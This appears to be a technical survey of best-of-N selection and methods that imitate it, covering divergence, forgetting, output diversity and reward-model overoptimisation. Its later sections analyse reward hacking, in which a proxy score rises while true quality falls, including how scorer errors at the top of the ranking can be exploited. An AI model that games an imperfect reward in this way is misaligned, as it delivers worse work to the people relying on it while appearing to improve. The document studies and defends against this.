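Gui and colleagues used response length to test how much a trait outside the reward changes in practice. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on human-preferred responses and used the result as their base model. The tasks were replying to single prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and summarising Reddit posts. They treated an existing reward model's ranking as the true one, and used that model to relabel the training preferences, rank the base model's eight responses to each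 prompt and judge the final win rates. This removed reward error from the experiment, so they could study what else changes as the win rate rises.

Gui and colleagues compared best-of-8 with models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a variant called IPO. Both methods learn from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The researchers trained the models on the datasets' original pairs and also on the best and worst of eight base-model responses, with several strengths of regularisation. For each model, they compared the win rate with the average response length and the estimated KL divergence.

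Best-of-8 achieved a high win rate (8/9, or 89%, for continuous rewards) with little change in length. DPO and IPO models with comparable win rates changed length far more, in some cases nearly doubling the average. The estimated KL divergence didn't reflect these differences.

The ideal solution for DPO is itself an exponential tilt by the reward, which would not change response length if length were unrelated to the reward. Much of the extra length therefore probably came from the training data or the optimisation. The data clearly mattered, since training on the base model's own best and worst responses worked substantially better than training on the original pairs.

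The result covers one trait, one reward model and a small base model. It suggests that this reward model gave little extra reward for length among the base model's own responses. Selecting with a length-biased scorer, such as the summary reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested with shortened edits, would probably shift length more.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

A model trained to imitate best-of-N needs only one generation per answer instead of N. The obvious method is supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses, which would reproduce the best-of-N distribution exactly given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. In practice, Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement over the base model, and Amini and colleagues also found a poor trade-off between reward and divergence.

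Gui and colleagues' alternative, BoNBoN, also learns from the losing responses. For continuous rewards, the log-ratio of best-of-N to the base model differs between the best and worst of N draws by an average of

(N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)).

For N = 8 this is 18.15. One part of the training loss is the squared difference between this target and the trained model's gap. Since N fixes the target, there is no KL penalty to tune. However, a model can widen the gap while making both responses less likely, as long as it lowers the probability of the worse one more. The lost probability shifts to other responses, and in their experiments these tended to be very long. The other part of the loss prevents this by keeping the winners likely, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The combined method outperformed either part alone and came closer to best-of-8 on both win rate and length.

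Amini and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to BoNBoN. In their film-review experiment, BoNBoN models supplied only 4% of the points on the frontier of win rate against KL, compared with 42% for DPO. In their summarisation experiment, which used a separate, larger reward model as the judge, BoNBoN and DPO were competitive at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but at higher temperatures their average rewards fell close to or below the base model's. Actual best-of-100 did best at every temperature. These results don't directly contradict Gui and colleagues, who used different tasks and judges, but they show that a model trained to imitate best-of-N can be more fragile than selection itself.

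Amini and colleagues' variational method treats N as a number in the training objective, so raising N requires no extra samples. In the film-review experiment, the method's quantile estimates hardly changed beyond about 200 base-model responses per prompt.

Sessa and colleagues studied two ways to measure a trained model's divergence from its best-of-N target. The first averages the log-ratio over best-of-N responses, which rewards the model for covering everything selection would return but can spread probability too widely. The second averages over the trained model's own responses. This steers the model away from outputs that selection would reject, though it can concentrate the model on too few answers. Their method, BOND, combines the two. In a summarisation test with N = 8, equal weights reduced both divergences, while using either one alone did worse on the other.

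The practical version of BOND draws one response from the model in training and two from a copy of it that is updated slowly. The first response gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both of the others and zero otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −log 2, which equals the log of its quantile. Sessa and colleagues used this version to fine-tune several released models in Google's Gemma family.

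The N-fold ceiling no longer applies to a trained model, whatever the training method, because its outputs aren't selected from N base-model draws. If best-of-100 produces a harmful output 1 time in 1,000, a trained model only 0.1 nats away from that distribution could produce it nearly 4% of the time.

### Whether divergence predicts forgetting

Training can also reduce a model's abilities on other tasks, because it changes the weights. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. On a small image task, results from both methods fell on a single curve. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports an R² of 0.96 and notes that it is surprising for a measurement that uses only prompts from the new task to predict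 lost performance on old ones.

*RL's Razor* also tests whether low KL divergence causes the reduction in forgetting. The experimenters constructed the training distribution that solved the new task with the lowest possible divergence from the base model and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model had a better trade-off between accuracy and forgetting than one trained with reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence here that low KL protects abilities nobody measured.

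*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. The estimates used only 100 examples each, so noise may partly explain the weaker correlation.

The direction of the divergence matters too. *Retaining by Doing* measures KL(p ‖ q), the reverse of the divergence normally quoted for best-of-N. For a model that imitates best-of-8 perfectly, the usual divergence is 1.20 nats and the reverse is 4.92, so the usual figure can't be used to look up forgetting on a curve plotted against the reverse.

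### An explicit penalty or a choice of N

Gui and colleagues argue for controlling divergence through N instead of penalising it, partly because KL is difficult to estimate and partly because policies at the same KL level can behave in radically different ways. Their length results illustrate the second point, and the rare-output calculation gives a more extreme case. Best-of-N also restricts every individual output, which a KL penalty doesn't.

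For a trained model, though, choosing N only sets a target, and how the model moves towards it during training still needs to be controlled. Although the BOND objective already contained a KL term, Sessa and colleagues added an explicit KL penalty when training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and tried strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Stronger penalties slowed the model's movement away from the base and could improve the reward it achieved at a given divergence.

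With an explicit penalty, the raw-reward tilt also moves the model less on prompts where rewards barely differ, which best-of-N does not do. This helps when the size of a reward is meaningful, but someone has to set the strength of the penalty. In Sessa and colleagues' tests, standard reinforcement learning was sensitive to that setting across values from 0.001 to 1, and BOND achieved a better trade-off than standard reinforcement learning did at any of those values.

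The two approaches can work together. Where rare harmful outputs are the main concern, however, only actual selection from N draws provides the ceiling.

### Variety among the answers

Selection necessarily reduces variety in one sense. If all of the base model's responses are equally likely, the KL divergence equals the loss of entropy, a standard measure of spread. Best-of-16 then reduces variety as much as removing 84% of the responses would. Whether a reader would notice depends on what the reward favours. If a model uses ten plots equally often in its stories and the reward is unrelated to plot, all ten stay equally common after selection, but if one plot always gets the highest reward, best-of-16 returns it 81% of the time.

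*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes variety among the candidates for one prompt from variety across a whole dataset of answers. It measured the second kind by dividing distinct words by total words. For Llama-3.1-8B with one watermarking method, this ratio rose from 0.1000 to 0.1034 with best-of-2, and the rise was similar with another method. This is a mild test, since choosing between two draws adds at most 0.19 nats of KL divergence. The ratio can also stay the same when answers become less varied in meaning.

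That kind of loss is clear in Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They followed Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through its stages of training, drawing 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. On creative writing, one version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The changes in semantic diversity, as percentages of the base model's level, were as follows:

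| Training route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (direct answers) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | Single stage | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the Think route's large early loss of diversity to its training data, about 2.3 million examples written by only two teacher models. The Instruct route started from the already narrowed Think model but used more varied sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of what was lost. None of these stages imitates best-of-N, so the figures don't measure its effect, but they show why the source of fine-tuning examples matters as well as their scores.

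Reinforcement learning has mixed effects on diversity. Diversity rose slightly during the Think model's reinforcement-learning stage, even though that stage had no KL penalty. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) instead found that variety in both meaning and style fell steadily during training, and that the model became more confident mainly because of the high-reward examples. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the starting point explains such differences, since a model that has already lost most of its variety can't lose much more.

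A fall in diversity does not by itself show that a model has lost useful alternatives, because some of the lost variety is mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base Olmo model was right 56% of the time and the Think model 93%. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the diversity loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems.

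Best-of-N also has less to choose from when a model's answers are less varied. On GSM8K, 16 answers from the fully trained Olmo models contained the equivalent of about 1.3 distinct answers.

### Faults that selection can't repair

Staying close to the base model also preserves its faults. In one of Gui and colleagues' examples, the base model answered a question about the Earth's shape by saying that people most commonly view it as flat. The BoNBoN model's answer to the same question first called the world largely flat, then described the evidence that it is roughly spherical. This is a single pair of samples, but simple arithmetic shows how a common error can survive selection. If 90% of the base model's answers contain a particular error, and the scorer always ranks answers without it higher, best-of-16 still returns the error 19% of the time. If the error doesn't affect the score, the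 rate stays at 90%.

Selection works best when the base model already produces good answers some of the time. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) contrasts best-of-N with majority voting, which succeeds in the long run only if the correct answer is the most common one. With a reliable scorer, best-of-N in principle needs only a nonzero probability of a correct answer. The base Olmo model produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on at least 94% of GSM8K problems, so a perfect checker could raise its accuracy from 56% to at least 94% without any training.

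The N-fold ceiling, however, applies to good answers as well as harmful ones. If the base model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-100 returns one at most 1% of the time, and if the model never finds one, no value of N will help. The ceiling also applies to combinations of traits, so best-of-N can return an answer that is both correct and short only if the base model sometimes writes one. If its correct answers are all long, selecting for correctness will make the output longer.

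## What sharper selection does when the reward is imperfect

If scores ranked responses exactly by quality, drawing more candidates would never make the selected response worse on average. But learned scores contain errors, and picking the highest score favours responses with large positive errors. As N grows, the true reward can therefore start to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

### The winner's curse

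In an auction, each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest estimate wins. That estimate is usually too high, so the winner overpays. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Khalaf and colleagues apply the term to best-of-N, where the highest-scoring response corresponds to the winning bid.

Suppose the true reward of the base model's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an independent normal error with the same mean and standard deviation. The response with the highest proxy reward among 16 draws then has an average proxy reward of 2.50, of which 1.25 is true reward and 1.25 is error. The split is even because true reward and error contribute equally to the variation in proxy reward.

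In this example, more draws still help. The winner's true reward averages 1.25 at N = 16, 1.66 at N = 64 and 2.29 at N = 1,000. The winner's curse makes the real gain smaller than the apparent one, but more draws can lower quality only if quality declines over some range as the score rises.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so for continuous scores its effect on quality depends on a single function. Let g(u) be the average true reward of the base model's responses at proxy quantile u. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

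f(N) = ∫ g(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, from 0 to 1.

Raising N moves the winner's quantile upwards. If g never decreases, f can't decrease either, however noisy the scores are. But if g drops near u = 1, a large enough N will move the winner's quantile into the range where g drops.

### A proxy that is wrong about its top 5%

The simplest example of such a drop is a proxy that ranks 95% of responses correctly but gives its highest scores to worthless ones. Let the true quality equal u up to 0.95 and zero above that. The integral then gives

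f(N) = N/(N + 1) · 0.95^(N+1).

| N | Average proxy quantile | Worthless winners | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 34% | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 64% | 0.32 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 |

Quality peaks at four candidates. With 14 or more, best-of-N does worse than a single unselected draw, even though the average proxy quantile keeps rising.

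Going from N to N + 1 candidates multiplies the expected quality by 0.95·(N + 1)²/(N(N + 2)), which exceeds 1 only when (N + 1)² is below 20. If the worthless share is ε instead of 5%, the condition becomes (N + 1)² < 1/ε, so the best N is close to 1/√ε. The best N is 9 or 10 when the top 1% of scores are worthless, and about 100 when only the top 0.01% are.

This proxy would do reasonably well in an ordinary test, ordering two random responses correctly about 90% of the time, because most pairs contain no response from the faulty region. But best-of-N gives the top-ranked responses much more weight than a test that averages over the base model's responses. Selection makes no response more than N times as likely, so it can multiply the mean squared error of the scores by up to N. This is why the error term in the regret bound of Huang and colleagues grows with √N.

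### Curves measured against a gold reward model

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality at many levels of optimisation would take a very large number of human judgements, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

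For best-of-N, the gain in gold reward over the base model fitted the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β·d), where d = √KL.

This expands to α·√KL − β·KL. The first term matches the square-root growth derived in earlier sections for an accurate reward, and the second subtracts a loss proportional to the KL divergence. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the gain peaked at 1 nat (about six candidates), it would return to zero at 4 nats (about 147 candidates). If it peaked at 4 nats, it would not return to zero until 16 nats (about 24 million candidates).

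The curve is an empirical fit, and other kinds of error produce other shapes. In the 5% example, the gain disappears at about 2.6 times the divergence at which it peaks, instead of four times.

For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d·(α − β·log d). It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients of both curves changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy reward model. Larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which builds on this design, describes the problem as persisting at every proxy size and training set size that Gao and colleagues tried.

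The preprint, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), reports several further comparisons:

- At a given KL divergence, reinforcement learning had both improved and overoptimised less than best-of-N. The relationship between proxy and gold reward was similar for the two methods, so the difference lay mainly in how much divergence each one used.
- A KL penalty in reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but brought no measurable improvement in gold reward at that divergence.
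- Larger base models started from better responses and gained less from optimisation. The gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same as for smaller models, and the gold reward peaked at about the same KL divergence.

The forum summary *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* concludes that KL divergence is not a reliable measure of how hard different methods have optimised. A limit on KL divergence, in nats, that is safe for best-of-N therefore can't simply be reused for a model trained by reinforcement learning, or vice versa.

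The gold model makes the experiment affordable, but it also limits what the experiment shows. The proxy learns from the gold model's consistent labels, whereas human labels vary between people and even for the same person. The gold model may also have faults, and if the proxy shares them, responses that exploit them would count as real improvements.

Later work extended the finding. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* kept the gold-model design but flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging quality, the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Overoptimisation therefore persisted without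 an explicit reward model. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't remove overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

### How many times the true reward can turn

Gao and colleagues' curve has one peak. Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that this shape is general. Their theorem concerns any selection rule with an adjustable sharpness θ, under three conditions:

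1. Moving to a sharper setting multiplies the density by a factor that strictly increases with the proxy quantile.
2. The rate at which the log-density changes with θ is continuous and strictly increasing in the quantile. For best-of-N this rate is 1/N + log u.
3. The true reward is bounded and non-negative.

Under the theorem's conditions, the expected true reward only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once as selection gets sharper. Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson satisfy the first two conditions, but soft best-of-N has no such guarantee.

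The theorem is false as stated, and a simple example shows why. Let the true reward be 1 for responses with a proxy quantile between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.99 and 0.999, and 0 for all others. This meets the third condition, and best-of-N meets the other two. The expected true reward is

f(N) = 0.6^N − 0.5^N + 0.999^N − 0.99^N.

| N | 1 | 2 | 7 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.081 | 0.685 | 0.368 |

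The reward rises, falls, rises and falls again. The published proof relies on a result about averaging one fixed function under different sharpness settings, but the function averaged in the proof changes with θ.

For best-of-N, the conclusion does hold under one more condition, which is that g, the average true reward at each proxy quantile, itself turns at most once. Integrating f by parts and differentiating with respect to N gives

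f′(N) = ∫ g′(u) · |log u| · u^N du.

Suppose g rises up to some quantile u₀ and falls after it. Dividing f′ by u₀^N leaves its sign unchanged and replaces u^N with (u/u₀)^N. As N grows, this factor shrinks for quantiles below u₀, where g′ is positive, and grows for quantiles above u₀, where g′ is negative. So once f′ is negative, it stays negative, and f has at most one peak. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a g that falls and then rises.

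Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns by the slope of the true reward at the two ends of the ranking:

| Pattern as selection sharpens | Slope at the lowest scores | Slope at the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Up | Up |
| Reward hacking (rise, then fall) | Up | Down |
| "Reward grokking" (fall, then rise) | Down | Up |
| Immediate decline | Down | Down |

The slope at the highest scores does decide what happens for very large N, because the winner's quantile approaches 1. The slope at the lowest scores is a poor guide to what happens first. If quality rises over the bottom 10% of the ranking and falls equally steeply over the rest, the table predicts an initial improvement, but even the second draw makes the average result worse. The change from one draw to two is

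f(2) − f(1) = ∫ g(u) · (2u − 1) du,

which is twice the covariance between the true reward and the proxy quantile. A second draw therefore helps exactly when the two are positively correlated over all of the base model's responses. Reward hacking combines a positive correlation overall with a decline at the top, and a proxy can easily have both.

The decline can be gradual. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, the true reward is proportional to u^12·(1 − u), where u is the response's percentile written as a fraction. This reward peaks at the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero. If the best possible response scores 1, the average true reward is 0.19 with one draw, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.32 with 80.

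### Two experiments with the fall

Khalaf and colleagues first tested their account on a deliberately corrupted proxy. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a small Pythia model and treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. The proxy gave the same scores except at the top, where better summaries got lower scores. This corrupted region covered between 5% and 20% of the summaries. They then ran best-of-N for N up to 1,000 and measured how often the winner's true reward was at least 10% higher than that of a random summary.

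That rate first rose and then fell, for both best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson. Even when only the top 5% was corrupted, a well-chosen soft rule did about 10% better than best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. Because the researchers built the fault in, the experiment shows how much harm a small fault at the top can do, but not how often trained reward models have one.

The second experiment used trained proxies and followed the gold-model design. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the gold scores. The proxies were much smaller, with 44 million parameters, and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs. Half of the training sets had correct labels, and the other half had 25% of the labels flipped at random. Khalaf and colleagues trained each version of the proxy four times and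 evaluated it on 800 prompts.

Reward hacking appeared in some runs even with correct labels, and it was more pronounced with flipped labels or less training data. Random flips leave the correct response labelled as the winner in 75% of pairs, so they weaken the training signal without reversing it. Ordinary estimation error can be enough to cause a fall in performance, even without deliberate bias in the labels.

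In some runs, however, the true reward fell from the first extra draw, so the best choice was a single unselected response. In others, with flipped labels and 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, the true reward stayed flat or declined at small and medium N, then rose suddenly at large N. Khalaf and colleagues do not explain this "grokking" pattern. Averaging over prompts may make such shapes more likely, because an average of single-peaked curves can have several peaks. A test that increases N only until the reward first declines could therefore miss a higher peak at larger N.

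### Accuracy on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues used problems with known answers, so they did not need a gold reward model. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they generated about 20,000 responses per problem from each of several open models. They drew random batches of N responses, used a reward model to select one from each batch, and checked its answer.

With OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project, accuracy rose above the base model's and then declined as N grew, while the average OASST score kept rising. The table below gives the change in accuracy at N = 8,192 as a percentage of each base model's accuracy, with reward models ordered from smallest to largest, left to right.

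| Base model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +1.2 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |

All four losses with OASST are more than two standard errors below zero. From the same pool of Mistral responses, OASST's choices were 12% less accurate than an unselected answer and ArmoRM's were 64% more accurate, so the candidates don't explain the losses. The larger reward models did better in every row, but they also differed in training data and method, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

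The outcome also depends on the task and the base model. On MATH, a set of harder problems, selection with OASST lowered Mistral's accuracy by 20% but raised Phi-3-Mini's by 3%, which is within the margin of error. On college mathematics and chemistry questions, it raised Llama-3-3B's accuracy by 17%, with a standard error of 10%. A reward model therefore has no single N that is safe across tasks and base models. These base models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the gains and losses may not carry over to current systems.

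A positive figure at N = 8,192 doesn't rule out an earlier, higher peak. But Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with N for some combinations of task, base model and reward model. To see why, they plotted the scores of correct and incorrect responses to one GSM8K problem. ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct response, so with enough draws best-of-N would always return a correct answer to that problem. When N is very large, only the response at the top of the ranking matters, so a reward model can make many mistakes lower down without affecting the result.

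### Light and heavy tails

Whether the top-ranked responses include good ones depends partly on how often very large errors occur. An error distribution has a *light tail* if errors become rare very quickly as their size increases, as in a normal distribution. It has a *heavy tail* if their frequency falls more slowly than exponentially with size, so that errors are occasionally enormous.

Comparing two imperfect scorers shows the effect. As before, let the true reward be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first scorer adds independent normal error with the same standard deviation. The second gives the exact true reward for 99% of responses but gives the other 1% an enormous score regardless of their quality, as a crude stand-in for a heavy tail. With the second scorer, the expected true reward is 0.99^N times the expected highest true reward among N responses,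 because a single faulty score in the batch determines which response is selected, and that response has an average true reward of 0.

| N | True reward, exact scores | True reward, normal error | True reward, 1% enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

Up to 16 draws, the scorer with rare enormous errors is better than the scorer that is always noisy. By 1,000 draws, the true reward from selecting with it has returned to the base model's average. It doesn't fall below that average because these errors are unrelated to quality. In the earlier 5% example, the errors favoured worthless responses, and the true reward fell well below the base model's. Errors with exponential tails lie on the boundary between the two scorers' errors. If the error has density proportional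 to e^(−|error|), the true reward levels off at 1 as N grows.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a related result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. When the reward error has a light tail, the optimal policy reaches arbitrarily high true reward as the penalty weakens. When the error has a heavy tail, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true reward than the base model.

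In the heavy-tailed case, the proxy reward can rise greatly while the divergence stays tiny. Suppose that the share of base-model responses scoring above s is 1/s², and that a policy returns a response scoring above one million once in every 1,000 answers and otherwise samples from the base model. Responses above that threshold score two million on average, so the policy's average proxy reward rises by about 2,000 points. Those responses have a base probability of one in a trillion, so the KL divergence is at most 0.001 × log(10^12), or 0.028 nats. If the extreme scores come from error, true quality barely changes. Raising the threshold s and returning such responses with probability 1/√s makes the proxy reward grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, so no KL penalty can prevent this.

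Best-of-N's ceiling on the likelihood ratio protects it against this particular policy. Making a one-in-a-trillion event happen once in 1,000 answers would take at least a billion draws per answer.

Kwa and colleagues also adapted a discrete optimisation method to measure the tails of existing reward models, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, which are common in real-world data. The finding is only partly reassuring for best-of-N, because squeezing every score into the range from 0 to 1 would remove any heavy tail without changing which candidate wins. A developer therefore has to check the quality of the top-ranked responses, whatever the distribution of the scores.

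### When more draws don't reduce quality

Quality doesn't fall as N grows if a higher score never means lower expected quality. This holds for a perfect checker and for a noisy reward model whose errors aren't concentrated among the highest-scoring responses. Even with a faulty proxy, N may be small enough that quality hasn't started to fall. Aminian and colleagues found that softer selection also limits the loss in quality, especially when the proxy is poor.

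Pass/fail checks are a useful special case, because an imperfect check still can't produce a fall in the pass/fail outcome that it is meant to measure, as long as passing is evidence of being right. Suppose that 20% of the base model's programs are correct and pass the tests, 2% are wrong but also pass, and the rest fail. If the program breaks ties at random, best-of-N returns a correct program with probability

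(20/22) · (1 − 0.78^N).

This is 20% for one draw, 57% for four and 89% for 16, and it levels off at 91%. All passing programs have the same score, so further draws can't favour the wrong ones. The percentage can still fall with more draws if a second, learned score is used to rank the passing programs.

The limit depends on how common correct solutions are compared with wrong ones that pass. On a harder problem, where 0.1% of the base model's programs are correct and 1% are wrong but pass, only about 9% of the passing programs are correct. Best-of-N's accuracy therefore rises with N from 0.1% towards a limit of about 9%.

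## Choosing how sharply to select

The proxy reward keeps rising as selection gets sharper, so a developer can't use it alone to decide when to stop. They also need some information about the true reward, or at least about how far the proxy departs from it.

### Tuning against a sample of true rewards

Khalaf and colleagues propose *HedgeTune*, an algorithm that chooses the sharpness once, before deployment, from responses that have both a proxy score and a true score. The true scores can come from checked answers, or from a judge that is too expensive to run on every candidate. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to quantiles, then looks for the setting at which a slight increase in sharpness would no longer change the average true reward. For best-of-N, this condition is

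∫ g(u) · (1 + N·log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, from 0 to 1,

where g(u) is the average true reward at proxy quantile u. The factor 1 + N·log u is negative below u = e^(−1/N) and positive above it. At N = 4 the boundary is the 78th percentile, so raising N slightly takes probability from responses below that point and gives it to those above. The integral is zero when the true reward gained above the boundary equals the true reward lost below it. In the earlier example of a proxy whose top 5% of responses are worthless, the solution is N = 3.94, which rounds to 4.

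For soft best-of-N, the number of candidates is fixed and HedgeTune adjusts the inverse temperature λ. A small increase in λ helps if, among the candidates for a prompt, higher proxy scores still go with higher true rewards. The best λ is where that covariance, weighted by the selection probabilities, averages zero over batches. (The published theorem uses the covariance over all selected responses, which is exact only for very large N. With one candidate, for instance, λ has no effect, yet that covariance is usually not zero. The algorithm itself uses the covariance within batches.)

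In Khalaf and colleagues' tests with trained proxies, tuning λ reached the peak true reward and avoided the later fall in true reward. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

HedgeTune relies on the true reward having a single peak, which isn't guaranteed. In the previous section's example with two peaks, a solver starting near N = 1 would stop at a true reward of about 0.13 and miss the value of 0.69 at N = 200. Plotting the estimated true reward over a wide range of N avoids this and needs no extra data, because the same scored responses can be used for every N.

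The estimates get less reliable as N grows, since they depend increasingly on the few top-ranked responses. For continuous scores, n randomly chosen responses with true scores are roughly as informative as n·(2N − 1)/N² direct judgements of best-of-N output. A sample of 1,000 is equivalent to about 440 judgements at N = 4 but only about 31 at N = 64.

### The case against relying on N

Even a perfectly tuned N may not be good enough. Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with a better policy, the comparator, and define *regret* as the comparator's expected true reward minus the algorithm's. Their bound on regret uses two quantities:

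- ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error over the base model's responses.
- C measures *coverage*. It is the comparator's likelihood ratio to the base model, averaged over the comparator's own responses. A low C means that the base model already gives good responses a fair amount of probability.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √N · ε,

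once N is large enough relative to C.

The first term is the loss from drawing too few samples. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it is under the base model, so it can't fully match a comparator that raises the probability of some responses by more than that. The comparator's likelihood ratio averages C over its own responses, so at most a fraction C/N of them can have a ratio above N. The logarithm comes from the extra draws needed to find good responses reliably.

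The second term is the loss caused by the scorer's errors, which grows with √N for the reason given in the previous section. More generally, a policy's average scoring error is at most √C′ · ε, where C′ is its own average likelihood ratio.

N is therefore both the search budget, which should be large, and the only regulariser, which should keep the output close to the base model. With R = 1, C = 4 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are equal at N = 54, where each is 0.074. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below ¼·√C·ε, which is 0.02 here without the factor of ¼.

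The gap widens in relative terms as scorers improve. The guarantee for tuned best-of-N shrinks with ε^(2/3) and the lower limit with ε, so cutting the scoring error by a factor of eight improves the guarantee by a factor of only four. A sharper analysis can't remove this gap, because for every N there are problems with good coverage on which best-of-N has regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In these problems, the scoring errors fall on rare responses, and these errors do little harm until N is large enough for those responses to appear among the samples.

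Best-of-N does much better if the comparator's *largest* likelihood ratio, C∞, is also small. The search term then falls exponentially, as e^(−N/C∞), and the tuned regret is about √C∞ · ε, up to a logarithmic factor. This covers tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. If the base model is right 20% of the time, a comparator that is always right can make every correct answer five times as likely, so C and C∞ are both 5. C∞ can also be much larger than C. If one in 1,000 of the comparator's responses has a ratio of 1,000 and the rest have a ratio near 1, C is about 2 while C∞ is 1,000.

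### Separating the search budget from the regulariser

Huang and colleagues' alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, gives the two jobs to separate numbers. N is the search budget, and β sets the strength of a penalty on the policy's average likelihood ratio, the quantity that limits how much scoring error it can exploit. (This is a chi-squared penalty, in place of the usual KL penalty.) The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's base probability by

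max( (r − τ)/β, 0 ),

where r is the proxy reward and τ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm approximates this policy as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the τ at which the multiplier averages 1 over these responses. This requires only sorting the scores and a running sum.
3. Go through another N responses one at a time. Reject any that score below τ, and accept the others with probability (r − τ)/(R − τ).
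4. Return the first response accepted. If none is, return one further draw.

In the experiments, the same responses served for steps 2 and 3.

Suppose that the scores in step 2 are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that R = 3. With β = 0.5, the cut-off is 1.5 and the multipliers are 0, 0, 1 and 3. If the same scores are equally common in step 3, the algorithm returns the response with score 3 75% of the time and the one with score 2 25% of the time. With β = 2, the cut-off is −0.5 and the algorithm can return any of the four responses, with probabilities ranging from 6% for the lowest score to 44% for the highest. With β = 0.25, it returns only the response with the highest score.

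The weights grow linearly with the score above the cut-off, whereas they grow exponentially under the tilt produced by a KL penalty. No response's probability can rise by more than a factor of R/β + 1, so about R/β draws are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. At R/β = 10, this limit is 11, while the KL-penalised tilt can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, and may need that many draws.

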